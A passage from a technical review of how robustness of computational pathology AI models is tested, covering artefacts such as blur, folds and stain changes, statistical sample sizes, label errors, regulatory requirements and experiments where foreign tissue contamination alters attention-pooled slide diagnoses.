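PPI = (AUROC₁ + AUROC₂ + … + AUROC_L) / L.

Because the PPI is an average, it can hide a large drop in performance. A model with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55 has the same PPI, 0.85, as a model whose AUROC is always 0.85. The PPI also depends on ordinary accuracy as well as robustness, so a model with an AUROC of 0.85 on clean images scores only 0.85 even if no alteration affects it. PPI values cannot be used to judge which defects matter most in a laboratory, because the researchers chose a maximum severity for each alteration and rescaled every range to run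 from 0 to 1.

Within the limit for each level, their software also searches for the version of the alteration that does the most harm to that image, so the scores are close to the worst case. This probably explains why noise and other pixel changes brought some PPIs down to about 0.4, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Adding foreign patches to a slide tests the pooling step as well as the encoder. Under attention pooling, a single high-scoring foreign patch can outweigh hundreds of the slide's own patches. Testers add one patch, then more, and note when the diagnosis changes. They also need a control, such as the same number of benign patches from the same foreign slide, because a different laboratory's stain could also change the diagnosis.

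The added patches are usually tidier than real contaminants. A real fragment may be a few cells wide, folded and out of focus, and a program's tissue detection may discard it before the encoder processes it. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues imitated real contamination more closely. They cut 20 examples of squamous cells, flat surface cells that often contaminate prostate biopsies, from real slides and placed one to three at random on each of the patches they tested. But they scored single patches, so the experiment cannot show whether a few stray cells would change the diagnosis of a whole slide.

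Testing on slides with real anomalies avoids the question of whether simulated ones are realistic. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) describes AIRAQC, a public set of 50 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research archive. Half of the slides have artefacts, and annotators outlined the blurred areas, pen marks, folds and air bubbles. Developers use the set to compare programs that detect artefacts, but a similar collection could test a diagnostic program. The main weakness of real anomalies is that there is no version of the same slide without the anomaly for comparison. If a program does worse on folded slides, the cause may be the fold or the organs or laboratories that folded slides tend to come from. A fresh section from the same block is the nearest substitute, though it shows slightly different tissue.

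Rescanning a slide gives a second image of the same tissue. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues scanned the same 51 slides on three scanners. The operator of one scanner had adjusted its brightness and contrast by eye, and the diagnostic program was much more sensitive to further increases in either on images from that scanner. Rescanning therefore tests the combined effect of a scanner and its settings. Restaining also allows a second image of the same tissue, but a technician must first strip the old stain, which can alter the tissue.

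Agreement between two scans is easy to measure because it requires no reference diagnosis. For the same reason, it is not evidence of accuracy. A program that called every slide benign would have perfect agreement between scans.

Without rescanned slides, researchers can look for batch effects, which are differences between images caused by the laboratory, stain or scanner rather than by disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses the PathoROB benchmark, which contains images of 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures whether images with similar feature vectors tend to share a tissue type or a medical centre. A low index is a warning, but it does not measure how many diagnoses would change.

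### How many slides a test needs

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of anomalous slides. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly

p = 3/n.

To show that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 anomalous slides, testers need to run it on about 3,000 such slides without a failure. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000.

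Few laboratories could collect 3,000 contaminated slides. Careful searches find contaminants on 1% to 3% of slides, so a laboratory would have to search between 100,000 and 300,000. Collecting 3,000 switched prostate biopsies would mean DNA-testing more than a million, at the 0.26% rate of complete switches that Pfeifer and Liu found. This difficulty is the strongest argument for simulating anomalies, even though the simulations are artificial.

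A looser bound on the failure rate is often good enough. If 3% of slides carry a contaminant and a program handles 30 contaminated slides without a failure, its failure rate on such slides is probably below 10%. Contamination would then cause a wrong answer on at most about 0.3% of all slides.

The n in the formula must count independent tests, and patches from one slide are not independent because they share a patient, a stain and a scan. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the features of seven foundation models could be used to identify which prostate slide a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time. For each of three test sets, Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues drew 120,000 patches from only 51 slides. If a system had no failures on one of these sets, counting patches would put its failure rate below 1 in 40,000, but counting slides would put it only below 1 in 17.

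Having patches from the same slide in both the training and test sets can also inflate accuracy. Yajnik and colleagues grouped patches with similar feature vectors and tested each model on a group it had not trained on. Compared with an ordinary random split, this lowered the average AUROC by 0.23 on PanNuke, a public dataset whose training and test data share patients and slides, but by only 0.02 on a dataset with separate test patients.

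Even a count of slides can mislead when a few of them dominate the score. Artefact detectors usually receive a pooled F1, for which testers add up the correct and incorrect pixels from all slides before calculating a single value. A slide with a huge blurred area then counts far more than a slide with one small fold. The Kish effective sample size gives the number of equally weighted slides that would be as informative:

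n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is a slide's share of the annotated area. Suppose 4 of 24 slides hold 70% of the area in equal shares, or 0.175 each, and the other 20 share the remaining 30%, or 0.015 each. The squares add up to 4 × 0.0306 + 20 × 0.000225, which is about 0.127, and n_eff is 1/0.127, or about 8.

### A reliability study of artefact benchmarks

Moutselos and Maglogiannis calculated an effective sample size of 6.2 for the 24 AIRAQC slides that an earlier group had used as a test set. Four slides held 70% of the scored area, and one of them held 27%.

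To find out which published findings from such a small set would hold up, researchers rebuilt an artefact detector from its published description, since its developers had released no code. The detector uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures, in this case of clean tissue. The software adds noise to a patch, the model restores it, and a large difference between the original and restored patches indicates an artefact. The developers had also added a training objective that pushes the internal features of clean and damaged patches apart.

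Moutselos and Maglogiannis accept a claim about such a detector only if it passes four checks:

1. Different test slides. They drew slides at random with replacement 20,000 times and recalculated F1 for each draw. To compare two detectors they used the same draw for both, so that neither got the easier slides.
2. A second training run. They trained the same detector again from a different random starting point and compared the gap between the two runs with the effect in question.
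3. A different split. They compared the standard division into training and test slides with 200 random ones.
4. Unstated steps. They listed steps that the published description left out and measured how far the choice at each step could shift the results.

The extra training objective passed, raising pooled F1 from 0.673 to 0.688 (95% interval for the gain, 0.004 to 0.034). The second run gave a gain of 0.019, and the two runs differed by only 0.0035. The gain was on pen marks, although the original developers had introduced the objective to help with folds and air bubbles.

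The rebuilt version did not reproduce the detector's reported advantage over GrandQC, a program trained on 420 hand-annotated slides. The original developers had reported an F1 of 0.784 for their detector and 0.762 for GrandQC. In the rebuilt version, GrandQC scored 0.755 and the detector 0.688. The interval for GrandQC's lead ran from −0.068 to 0.213, so it is unclear from these slides which program is better. GrandQC's lead also disappeared, with its F1 falling to 0.691, when the researchers left out its category for dark spots and foreign objects, which the AIRAQC annotations lack.

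Over all annotated area, the standard split had an effective sample size of 3.9, compared with a median of 5.4 for the random splits. Only 7% of the random splits had a smaller one. The scored area for air bubbles came from only two slides, so the sensitivity estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.950.

The most troubling result came from a step that the original description did not mention, in which software separates tissue from bare glass before looking for artefacts. Moutselos and Maglogiannis used a common method that treats strongly coloured or dark areas as tissue. Blur makes tissue paler and brighter, so the method discarded 41.4% of the annotated blur but only 2.6% of the air bubbles. Sensitivity to blur was 0.892 when they ignored the discarded areas and 0.527 when they included them. A looser threshold would not solve this, because blur weakens the colour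 and darkness that the method measures. Diagnostic programs begin with a similar step, so they too may lose blurred tissue, and any tumour in it, before it reaches the model.

The study covers one detector and one set of 50 slides. The rebuilt detector was trained on 2,185 clean patches, far fewer than the 63,000 that the original's developers reported, which may account for part of its lower score. The smaller training set does not affect the calculations of effective sample size, which depend only on the annotations. Any small set in which a few slides hold most of the damage will have the same weakness.

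### Wrong reference labels

All of these tests except the comparison of rescans assume that the reference label is right. Labels often come from the diagnostic report, which describes a whole case, so a slide without tumour may be labelled "cancer" because another slide in the case contains tumour. Annotators can overlook a tiny metastasis or outline it badly, and two pathologists may disagree. A laboratory may also have swapped the specimen before the diagnosis.

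If a fraction r of labels in a two-answer test is wrong, and a program's errors are unrelated to the label errors, a program with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r.

A perfect program scores 99% when 1% of labels are wrong. In a test on 3,000 slides it would appear to fail 30 times, so the test could not show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even at the rate of 1.1 labelling errors per 1,000 cases that American laboratories recorded, it would appear to fail about three times.

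Random label errors distort a drop in accuracy less than they distort the accuracy itself. By the same formula, the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2r, so with 5% of labels wrong, a true drop of 10 percentage points appears as 9. The distortion is worse if errors cluster on the anomalous slides, as is likely, because blurred tissue is harder for annotators too. If 1% of labels are wrong on clean slides and 6% on blurred ones, a program that is always right will seem to lose 5 points because of blur.

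Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues avoided most wrong labels by keeping only patches on which the program's output matched the label. This also removed the patches that were hardest for the program, which damage would perhaps affect most.

An error in a popular public dataset affects many studies. *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes* reviews 73 studies, of which 26 used Camelyon16, a set of 399 lymph node slides from patients with breast cancer. Another eight used PatchCamelyon, which is made of patches cut from those slides. Yajnik and colleagues also used PatchCamelyon as one of their four datasets. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, point out that nobody had thoroughly evaluated the quality of the Camelyon labels. They reprocessed 1,399 Camelyon slides and their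 labels. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable, because a program's measured accuracy can change when the labels do, even if its answers stay the same.

### Failure mode analysis

No laboratory can test every anomaly at every severity, so testers have to choose. One way to choose is failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. A team lists how each step of a process could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on each of three scales: severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores and addresses the failures with the highest products first. A medical algorithmic audit applies this method to diagnostic software. Auditors also look for features that the program's errors have in common, compare its accuracy across groups of patients, and try to make it fail.

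A team auditing a prostate program might arrive at these scores:

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold beside the tumour | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| Fragment of another man's tumour on the slide | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Two men's cores swapped | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Of the three anomalies, folds are the easiest to simulate and the least urgent to test. Tests for foreign fragments start with patches added to the images, then use real floaters if the laboratory has kept any. Testing on images alone is not enough for swaps because nothing in the image is wrong, so the team has to test whatever compares the slide with the patient's record.

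The scores are rough judgements, and small changes can reorder the list. If the team raised the frequency score for swaps from 1 to 2, their product would double and swaps would top the list. The method also covers only failures that somebody thinks of, so reviewing the program's actual errors is also useful.

### What regulators and professional bodies require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories*, the online text of the federal rules, sets conditions for software that helps pathologists read whole-slide images. The software's training data must represent the conditions it is likely to encounter, including different fixation times, processing techniques, sites and patients. The maker must measure how much results vary between operators, scanners and sites, using specimens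 from "the entire spectrum of challenging cases", and compare pathologists' accuracy with and without the software.

The labelling must describe when the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor, and must state that users should apply safeguards such as quality control. The rule does not mention contaminants or mislabelled slides, set a number of anomalous slides for testing, or require a test of abstention. Unless FDA reviewers ask for more, a maker may be able to warn users about bad slides without measuring how the software handles them. The conditions for slide scanners are more specific about defects and include bench tests of focus, tissue coverage and the joins between image strips.

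FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on all medical devices that use AI, comes closer to requiring tests on anomalies. It recommends that makers assess, as far as the risk warrants, robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", which surely include folds and floaters. The draft also refers to an older rule that essentially requires failure mode analysis, since makers must identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, including hazards that result from user error.

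The draft recommends that annotators assign reference labels without knowing each other's decisions, and that makers describe the uncertainty of the reference standard and plan for incorrect annotations. Makers may clean their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. So a maker should remove blurred slides from the test set only if its product also removes them.

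The draft is not binding and had not been finalized as of July 2026. The FDA lists the final version among the lower priorities on its agenda for the 2026 fiscal year. For generative AI, which includes models that write free-text answers about slides, the agency has published only a discussion paper. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the agency's proposal for benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, an approach loosely modelled on the training of doctors.

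The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, revised the digital pathology section of its checklists in December 2025. The changes that Newitt (2026) describes mostly concern pathologists who read slides away from the laboratory; for instance, their reports must now identify where they did so. Albert (2025) reports that a College committee is writing a guide to AI in laboratories, and that laboratories should rigorously validate even FDA-approved AI tools.

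*Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the College's guideline on slide scanning, recommends testing at least 60 cases that reflect routine work. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart, and agreement in fewer than 95% of cases is a cause for concern. The guideline explicitly excludes automated image analysis, and its sample size is poorly suited to testing anomalies. A program that handled all 60 cases correctly could still have a failure rate of 5%. With one slide per case, the set would probably contain no more than two slides with contaminants, and most likely no swapped specimen, so a laboratory would have to add anomalous slides on purpose to learn how a program handles them.

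## Folds, blur, stains and other artefacts

An artefact is an image feature introduced by preparing or scanning the specimen. Most artefacts do not change the correct diagnosis, but they can change a program's answer, depending on which features it uses. Developers do not choose these features, because the program learns whichever ones separated the diagnoses in its training images.

### What each artefact does to the image

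A scanner that focuses at the wrong height spreads the light from each point of tissue over a small disc, so the finest structures fade first. Many prostate cancer cells have a prominent nucleolus, a dark dot in the nucleus perhaps two micrometres across. At half a micrometre per pixel, a common resolution, the dot is about four pixels wide. Slight blur smears it but leaves the outlines of the glands clear. A pathologist can usually judge the tissue by its glands, but a patch classifier that relies on nuclear detail may mistake the blurred nuclei for benign ones.

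Threads, dust, bubbles and pen marks hide tissue. A thread does further damage because it usually puts the area around it out of focus.

Stain changes and folds both alter how much light the tissue absorbs. If I₀ is the brightness of bare glass and I is the brightness of a pixel, the optical density is

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀),

and it is proportional to the amount of dye in the light's path. A nucleus that lets through 10% of red light has an optical density of 1. With half as much haematoxylin the density is 0.5 and the nucleus lets through 32%, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255 its red value rises from about 26 to 81. A tired stain bath can shift every nucleus on the slide in this way. A fold has the opposite effect. Two layers of tissue double the density, so pale tissue that lets through half the light now lets through a quarter. The nuclei of both layers also overlap, and dark, crowded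 nuclei are a typical sign of cancer.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, trace other damage to physical causes. A defective blade tears the section, and a loose one cuts alternating thick and thin bands that take up different amounts of stain. Wax left in the tissue also makes the stain uneven.

Artefacts in the training images can also cause errors. *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma* describes training slides of nerve tumours in which the schwannoma samples were smaller than the others, so a larger share of their patches showed bare glass and jagged "staircase" edges. A model could learn to associate jagged edges with schwannoma and then fail on the test slides, which had blur and scanning defects instead.

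### The 2021 stress test

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues measured many of these effects in a stress test of a prostate cancer detector. Its developers had trained it on about 1.5 million patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and it had been more than 98% accurate on slides from elsewhere. It sorts patches 150 micrometres wide into tumour, benign glands and tissue without glands. Each of the six test sets held 50,000 tumour patches, 50,000 benign gland patches and 20,000 patches of other tissue. One set came from the detector's own training images and served as a control. The detector lost the least accuracy on this set, so it probably still relied on details specific to those images.

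The 12 conditions were blur, stretching, brightness, contrast, dark spots, threads, stray squamous cells, fat from fingerprints, staining, JPEG compression, flips and rotations. Flips and rotations were the harmless baseline.

| Change to the patches | F1, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Flip | Above 0.98 |
| Random rotation | Above 0.976 |
| Stretching | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| JPEG quality reduced from 80 to 15 | Above 0.95 |
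| Thread across the tissue | As low as 0.92 |

A thread reduced performance about three times as much as the worst rotation did, while the mildest stretching reduced it no more than a rotation could. JPEG compression discards fine detail to make files smaller, and scanners commonly save images at a quality of 80. The detector's accuracy began to fall at 75 and collapsed below 15. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues advise against any setting below 80, partly because people do not notice the change between 90 and 30.

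At the two mildest levels of blur, which pathologists found tolerable, the detector missed 372 (0.7%) and then 2,476 (5.0%) of 50,000 tumour patches. These results often raise concern because guidelines let pathologists decide whether a scan is sharp enough, and a scan that satisfies a pathologist might still mislead the detector. But if blur caused only misses, F1 would be 0.996 at the first level and 0.975 at the second, a drop about as large as rotation causes. Blur is more concerning at higher levels, where accuracy kept falling. It also mainly causes missed tumours, which are more dangerous than false alarms because a pathologist is likely to check an area that the detector marks as cancer.

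Almost all the false alarms came from benign glands. On 20,000 patches of tissue without glands, such as fat, muscle and nerve, the detector raised 138 false alarms (0.69%) under the harshest compression, and its false-alarm rate was below 0.08% under every other condition. Benign glands near a tumour were especially likely to cause false alarms, often because they already had precancerous changes. Three of the test sets took their benign patches from such areas and gave up to four times as many false alarms as two sets that mostly did not.

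To find out how the artefacts caused errors, the researchers made heatmaps of the areas that most influenced each answer. Threads, dark spots and stray cells seemed to hide useful features without adding false ones. Under blur, the detector used roughly the same areas even when its answer changed from tumour to benign. Stretching and stain changes shifted the important areas around the patch. Stretching also caused the most false alarms, perhaps because distorted benign glands resemble cancer. These explanations are plausible but not firmly established, because the published heatmaps show only a few patches.

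### What patch scores leave out

In practice, stronger contrast or a darker stain might correct a wrong answer, but the test could not detect this because the original answer for every patch was correct. The test therefore measures how fragile correct answers are, not the net change in accuracy.

Error rates for slides can also differ from error rates for patches. Suppose a program reports cancer if any patch looks cancerous, and its errors on different patches are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per patch, it would wrongly report cancer on 63% of benign slides that have 1,000 patches of glands. Missed patches matter less when a tumour is large. If the program misses 5% of tumour patches, it will miss one in 20 tumours that cover a single patch, but almost none that cover ten.

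However, the errors in the 2021 test were not independent. Many of the tumour patches that the detector missed under blur contained a single cancerous gland or less. Others showed well-differentiated cancer, which resembles normal tissue. A small tumour has few other patches to make up for a miss, and a blurred area may cover the whole tumour.

The damage was also simulated, and the researchers left out folds because they were too difficult to generate. Real slides can be damaged instead. For the test set described in *GrandQC*, a technician made folds by pulling gently on the tissue, trapped air under badly placed coverslips and put drops of glue on the glass to spoil the focus. These 318 slides were used to test a program that detects artefacts, but scanning such slides before and after the damage would also be a good test of a diagnostic program.

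### Suites of simulated damage

Later researchers made standard sets of image damage to compare models. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) uses nine types of damage at five severities and also measures confidence. A model's confidence should fall as damage increases, so the measure counts the swaps between neighbouring values needed to put the confidences in falling order. A model that grows more confident as the image gets worse scores badly, even if its answer is right.

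The suite also reports relative corruption error, the error on damaged images divided by the error on clean ones. This ratio can favour poor models. If one model's error rises from 2% to 10% and another's from 10% to 30%, their ratios are 5 and 3, so the second model scores better although the first has lower error on both kinds of image.

OmniCE, the suite by Huang and colleagues, has 21 types of damage at five severities, which senior pathologists confirmed were realistic. The software changes the amounts of dye through the optical density formula, models cracks with engineering software that calculates how a sheet of material deforms when pulled, and makes folds by adding the densities of overlapping layers. The researchers tested four networks that outline diseased areas on images of whole colorectal sections. On clean images, the networks had Dice scores (F1 calculated over pixels) of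 0.75 to 0.78.

| Damage | Loss of Dice score across the four networks |
|---|---|
| Bubbles | Less than 0.01 |
| Cracks | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Folds | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Poor focus | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Too little haematoxylin | 0.30 to 0.54 |
| Overexposure | 0.39 to 0.67 |

Weak haematoxylin and overexposure did far more harm than folds or blur, probably because they change the whole image, while a bubble or fold affects one area. These networks had been trained only on clean images, without such colour variation. Even a realistic severity may be uncommon, because a laboratory would probably restain a very pale slide, though it would leave a small fold alone if the pathologist could read around it.

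### Whether newer models lose less

Yajnik and colleagues compared twelve pathology foundation models with two ResNets, which are older and smaller convolutional networks. The foundation models were generally better. EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 had the highest scores on damaged patches, while the ResNets and the earlier, smaller foundation models had the lowest. Scores rose with model size up to about 300 to 600 million parameters and then levelled off, and the three models with more than a billion parameters were no better. Noise, brightness changes and compression did the most harm, and blur and rotation did the least.

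Because these scores also reward accuracy on clean images, some of the newer models' lead may come from starting higher, not from losing less.

In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) classified single cells in images 40 pixels wide, taken from colorectal cancers stained to show immune cells. Blur with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 pixels had little effect. At 1.6 pixels, the average F1 of the foundation model UNI, partly retrained for the task, fell from 0.78 to 0.47. A much smaller network trained from scratch fell from 0.92 to 0.58, so UNI was no more robust to blur. But the researchers had to enlarge each cell image to 224 pixels for UNI, which was trained on ordinary patches, and it may be more robust to blur in images of the usual size.

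The largest slide-level test, by Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, covered 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect that affects the treatment of bowel cancer. They trained 300 of the models themselves, with attention pooling on features from UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 or Virchow2. They separated the two dyes in slides from 738 other patients and recoloured the slides in four ways: weak stain, strong stain, very similar dye colours and very distinct dye colours.

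The median change in AUROC was less than 0.01 under all four conditions, but the largest fall was 0.078, when the dyes had similar colours. The gap between a model's best and worst AUROC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, and accuracy on the original slides predicted this gap only weakly. Ten models had an AUROC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03, and the largest fall among them was 0.019. A laboratory could therefore reasonably use stain tests to choose between equally accurate models.

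The strong stain gave the best AUROC for 127 of the 306 models, compared with 65 for the original stain, so a change in the image can improve accuracy as well as lower it. But the researchers gave every slide the same strength of strong stain, which also removed differences between slides, so the test may understate the harm when stain strength varies from day to day. AUROC also would not reveal a uniform shift in the scores. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used physical restaining for sarcomas, which is more realistic. However, according to Schoenpflug and colleagues, physical restaining makes it difficult to attribute a change in accuracy to one property of the stain.

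The ranking of foundation models depends on the test. Virchow2 was among the most robust in Yajnik and colleagues' tests, but less stable than UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 in the bowel cancer test. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, which combines colour changes, noise and rotation, the two Virchow models had the largest drops in accuracy on unfamiliar prostate slides. That benchmark has only nine slides and excludes any with significant artefacts, poor focus or tissue damage.

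Some systems lose very little performance when the scanner changes. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports average Dice scores between 82.9% and 84.6% for a program that outlined tumours on the same slides scanned on five scanners. Recent models appear less affected by changes in colour than older networks, but the evidence on blur is mixed. The bowel cancer test did not cover folds, blur or bubbles, so it does not show whether foundation models withstand them on whole slides.

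### Artefacts in the pooling step

A good encoder does not fully protect a slide-level model, because attention pooling may give a high weight to a patch without useful tissue. Moutselos and Maglogiannis point out that the model has no way to signal when this happens.

In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined CLAM models trained to find breast cancer in Camelyon16 lymph nodes. CLAM's tissue detection had included scanner marks outside the tissue on 27 of 244 slides. The researchers removed every patch that was more than half background and reran the same models. On four of the 27 slides, the prediction changed in at least one of three separately trained models.

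On one slide with cancer, background patches made up 19.5% of the total but received 94.9% of the attention. Without them, the average probability of cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.15 and all three models wrongly called the slide benign. Their original, correct answer depended on patches that were mostly bare glass. All such patches were removed, so the scanner mark itself may not have caused the error. Even so, a correct answer on a slide with artefacts does not prove that the model used the tissue.

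### Correcting stains and training with artefacts

Software can compensate for variable colour through stain normalization, which recolours each image to match a reference slide. The prostate detector in the 2021 test needed this step because its developers had trained it on normalized images. It lost accuracy on images in their original colours, and substantially more when the researchers recoloured the images to mimic poorly stained slides.

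Stain normalization is less useful for foundation models and can make their results worse. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* compares results with and without it on 289 cases of womb cancer from a hospital outside the training data. Normalization lowered average AUROC from 0.753 to 0.701 with features from CTransPath, an early foundation model, and from 0.761 to 0.688 with UNI. Perhaps recoloured images look less like the slides these encoders were trained on.

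The alternative is data augmentation, in which the model sees damaged images during training with their correct labels. If a patch is labelled "tumour" both when it is sharp and when it is blurred, training favours features that survive the blur. Huang and colleagues trained a network on lymph node patches from three hospitals and tested it on two others. Without augmentation, its accuracy at the two test hospitals was 75.3% and 57.2%. AugMix, a general method that mixes ordinary image changes, raised this to 86.6% and 76.9%. AugMix with OmniCE damage reached 94.9% and 92.2%.

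Most of that gain may come from the colour changes. A similar network trained with random changes to the two dyes alone had reached 88.0% and 91.6%, so training with the full range of damage added only 0.6 points at the second hospital. The test measured accuracy at new hospitals, which use different stains and scanners, but not on slides with folds or bubbles.

PathQCAug, developed by Parreño Centeno and colleagues, uses real artefacts instead of simulated ones. They cut folds, pen marks, blur and other defects from annotated slides and pasted them onto half of the training patches, covering 5% to 35% of each. The task was to separate breast tumour from stroma, the supporting tissue around it, with the foundation model CONCH v1.5 as the encoder. In the hardest test, they covered about 30% of each of 288 patches with artefacts from other slides.

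They also trained models with two control methods. Random erasing filled the same shapes with the patch's average colour and some noise, to test whether hiding part of the image was enough. The other control pasted in clean tissue, to test whether any foreign material would work. Each method had three training runs.

| Training method | Average Dice score under severe artefacts |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.836 |
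| Clean tissue pasted in | 0.844 |
| Random erasing | 0.852 |
| Real artefacts pasted in | 0.896 |

Real artefacts outperformed both controls in all three runs, so the model seems to have learned something about how artefacts look. The gain was about the same (0.061 rather than 0.059) when the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained only the small network that takes its features as input. A laboratory might therefore get the benefit without retraining a foundation model.

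The test favours the method, because the researchers pasted artefacts into the training and test images in the same way, though from different slides. They chose the 288 patches because the software estimated that natural artefacts already covered at least 0.5% of the area. Before they pasted in more artefacts, the score was 0.914 with or without augmentation. Augmentation therefore did not lower the score on ordinary images, but it also brought no measurable gain on the natural artefacts, most of which may have been too small to matter.

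## Tissue from another patient on the slide

Unlike folds, blur and poor staining, a contaminant leaves the image of the patient's own tissue intact, so the evidence for the correct diagnosis is still on the slide. A program can give the wrong answer anyway, because it condenses all the patches, including the foreign ones, into one summary.

### How a few foreign patches can change the answer

Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight given to foreign patches reduces the weight left for the patient's tissue. Jeffery Goldstein, a pathologist at Northwestern University in Chicago, calls this "zero sum" in the university's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’*.

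Suppose a program's last layer is linear, so that the slide's score is the weighted average of the scores of its patches, and the program reports cancer when the score is above 0. A benign slide has 1,000 patches, each with a relative weight of 1 and a score of −0.5. Ten foreign patches then land on it, each with relative weight w and score c. The slide's score becomes

(10wc − 500) / (1000 + 10w),

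and the answer changes to cancer when wc is greater than 50. With w = 20 and c = 4, the score is +0.25. The foreign patches make up 1% of the slide but have a sixth of the total weight.

Foreign patches need both a high weight and a high score to change the answer. Ten foreign patches of ordinary weight would need a score above 50, and heavily weighted patches with a score near 0 would only pull the slide's score towards 0. The answer changes more easily on slides that are already close to the threshold. If the patient's patches scored −0.1 instead of −0.5, a wc of 10 would be enough.

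Contaminants can also hide cancer. If ten of the 1,000 patches are the patient's own tumour, with weight 20 and score 4, the slide scores +0.26. Ten foreign patches with weight 20 and score −2 lower the score to −0.07, and the program classifies the slide as benign although the tumour is still there.

Many real classifiers are nonlinear and pass the summary through further layers. This makes the tipping point harder to calculate, but foreign patches still shift the summary in the same way.

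### The Northwestern experiments

*Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* provides the most direct evidence. Irmakci and colleagues trained four slide-level programs with attention pooling, then added foreign tissue to the test slides. Three programs analyzed the placenta. One was trained to detect decidual arteriopathy, an abnormality of the mother's small arteries associated with high blood pressure in pregnancy. Another estimated gestational age (the length of the pregnancy) from the maturity of the tissue. The third classified slides as infarct (tissue that died when its blood supply failed), thrombus (clotted blood), fibrin deposit, or none of these. The fourth program was trained to detect cancer in prostate needle biopsies and used 2,602 blocks from 647 patients.

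The contaminants came from nine slides, one each of bladder tumour, blood, colon, fallopian tube, placenta, prostate, skin, small bowel and umbilical cord. The researchers converted patches from these slides into feature vectors and added a random selection to the patient's own vectors, without removing any of the patient's. They expressed the amount of contamination as a percentage of the patient's patches, so 10% bladder means ten bladder patches for every 100 of the patient's.

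| Program | Result on clean slides | Most harmful contaminant | Result with contaminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidual arteriopathy | Balanced accuracy 0.74 | Prostate | 0.69 with 1%, close to chance with 10% |
| Gestational age | Average error 1.66 weeks | Bladder | 2.37 weeks with 5%, 3.36 with 10%, 6.87 with 30% |
| Placental lesions | 4 slides wrongly called thrombus | Blood | 26.5 slides with 20%, 64.2 with 70% |
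| Prostate cancer | 20 false alarms on 314 benign blocks | Bladder | 51 with 10%, 197 with 100% |

The figures for contaminated slides are averages over repeated random selections, which is why some are not whole numbers.

The type of error depended on the contaminating tissue. In the arteriopathy program, bladder, fallopian tube and small bowel caused false alarms, while prostate, blood and umbilical cord caused missed cases. A laboratory therefore could not compensate by raising or lowering the program's threshold.

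The gestational-age figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average error of 2.371 weeks with 10% bladder, and the version in *Modern Pathology* (2024) repeats this. The results section of the 2023 preprint gives 2.37 weeks for 5% bladder and 3.36 for 10%. The table above uses the results-section figures because they cover several amounts. One of the two percentages is presumably a mistake. Either way, 10% bladder added at least five days to the average error.

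Bladder tissue also made nearly all the pregnancies look shorter than they were, so the order of the cases hardly changed. R² here measured how well the estimates followed the true ages. A developer who checked only R² would have missed the problem, because with 30% bladder tissue it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, although the average error was almost seven weeks.

Blood caused the lesion program to misclassify normal slides as thrombi. With 20% blood, the number of slides wrongly called thrombus rose from 4 to about 26, but balanced accuracy fell only from 0.894 to 0.891. The abstract calls these errors false negatives, but the results section describes false positives. Telling loose blood from a clot is a core skill for pathologists, who look for the lines of Zahn, a layered pattern found in true clots.

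The researchers took the ten patches of the bladder slide with the highest attention weights and added only those to each prostate biopsy. The prostate program then reported cancer in 306 of 316 benign blocks (97%). According to the study, the ten patches covered 0.033 square millimetres. That would be right for patches taken at the scanner's full resolution, but at the 20× magnification stated for the prostate program they would cover about 0.14 square millimetres. Both areas are far below the average size of a contaminant, about 1 square millimetre.

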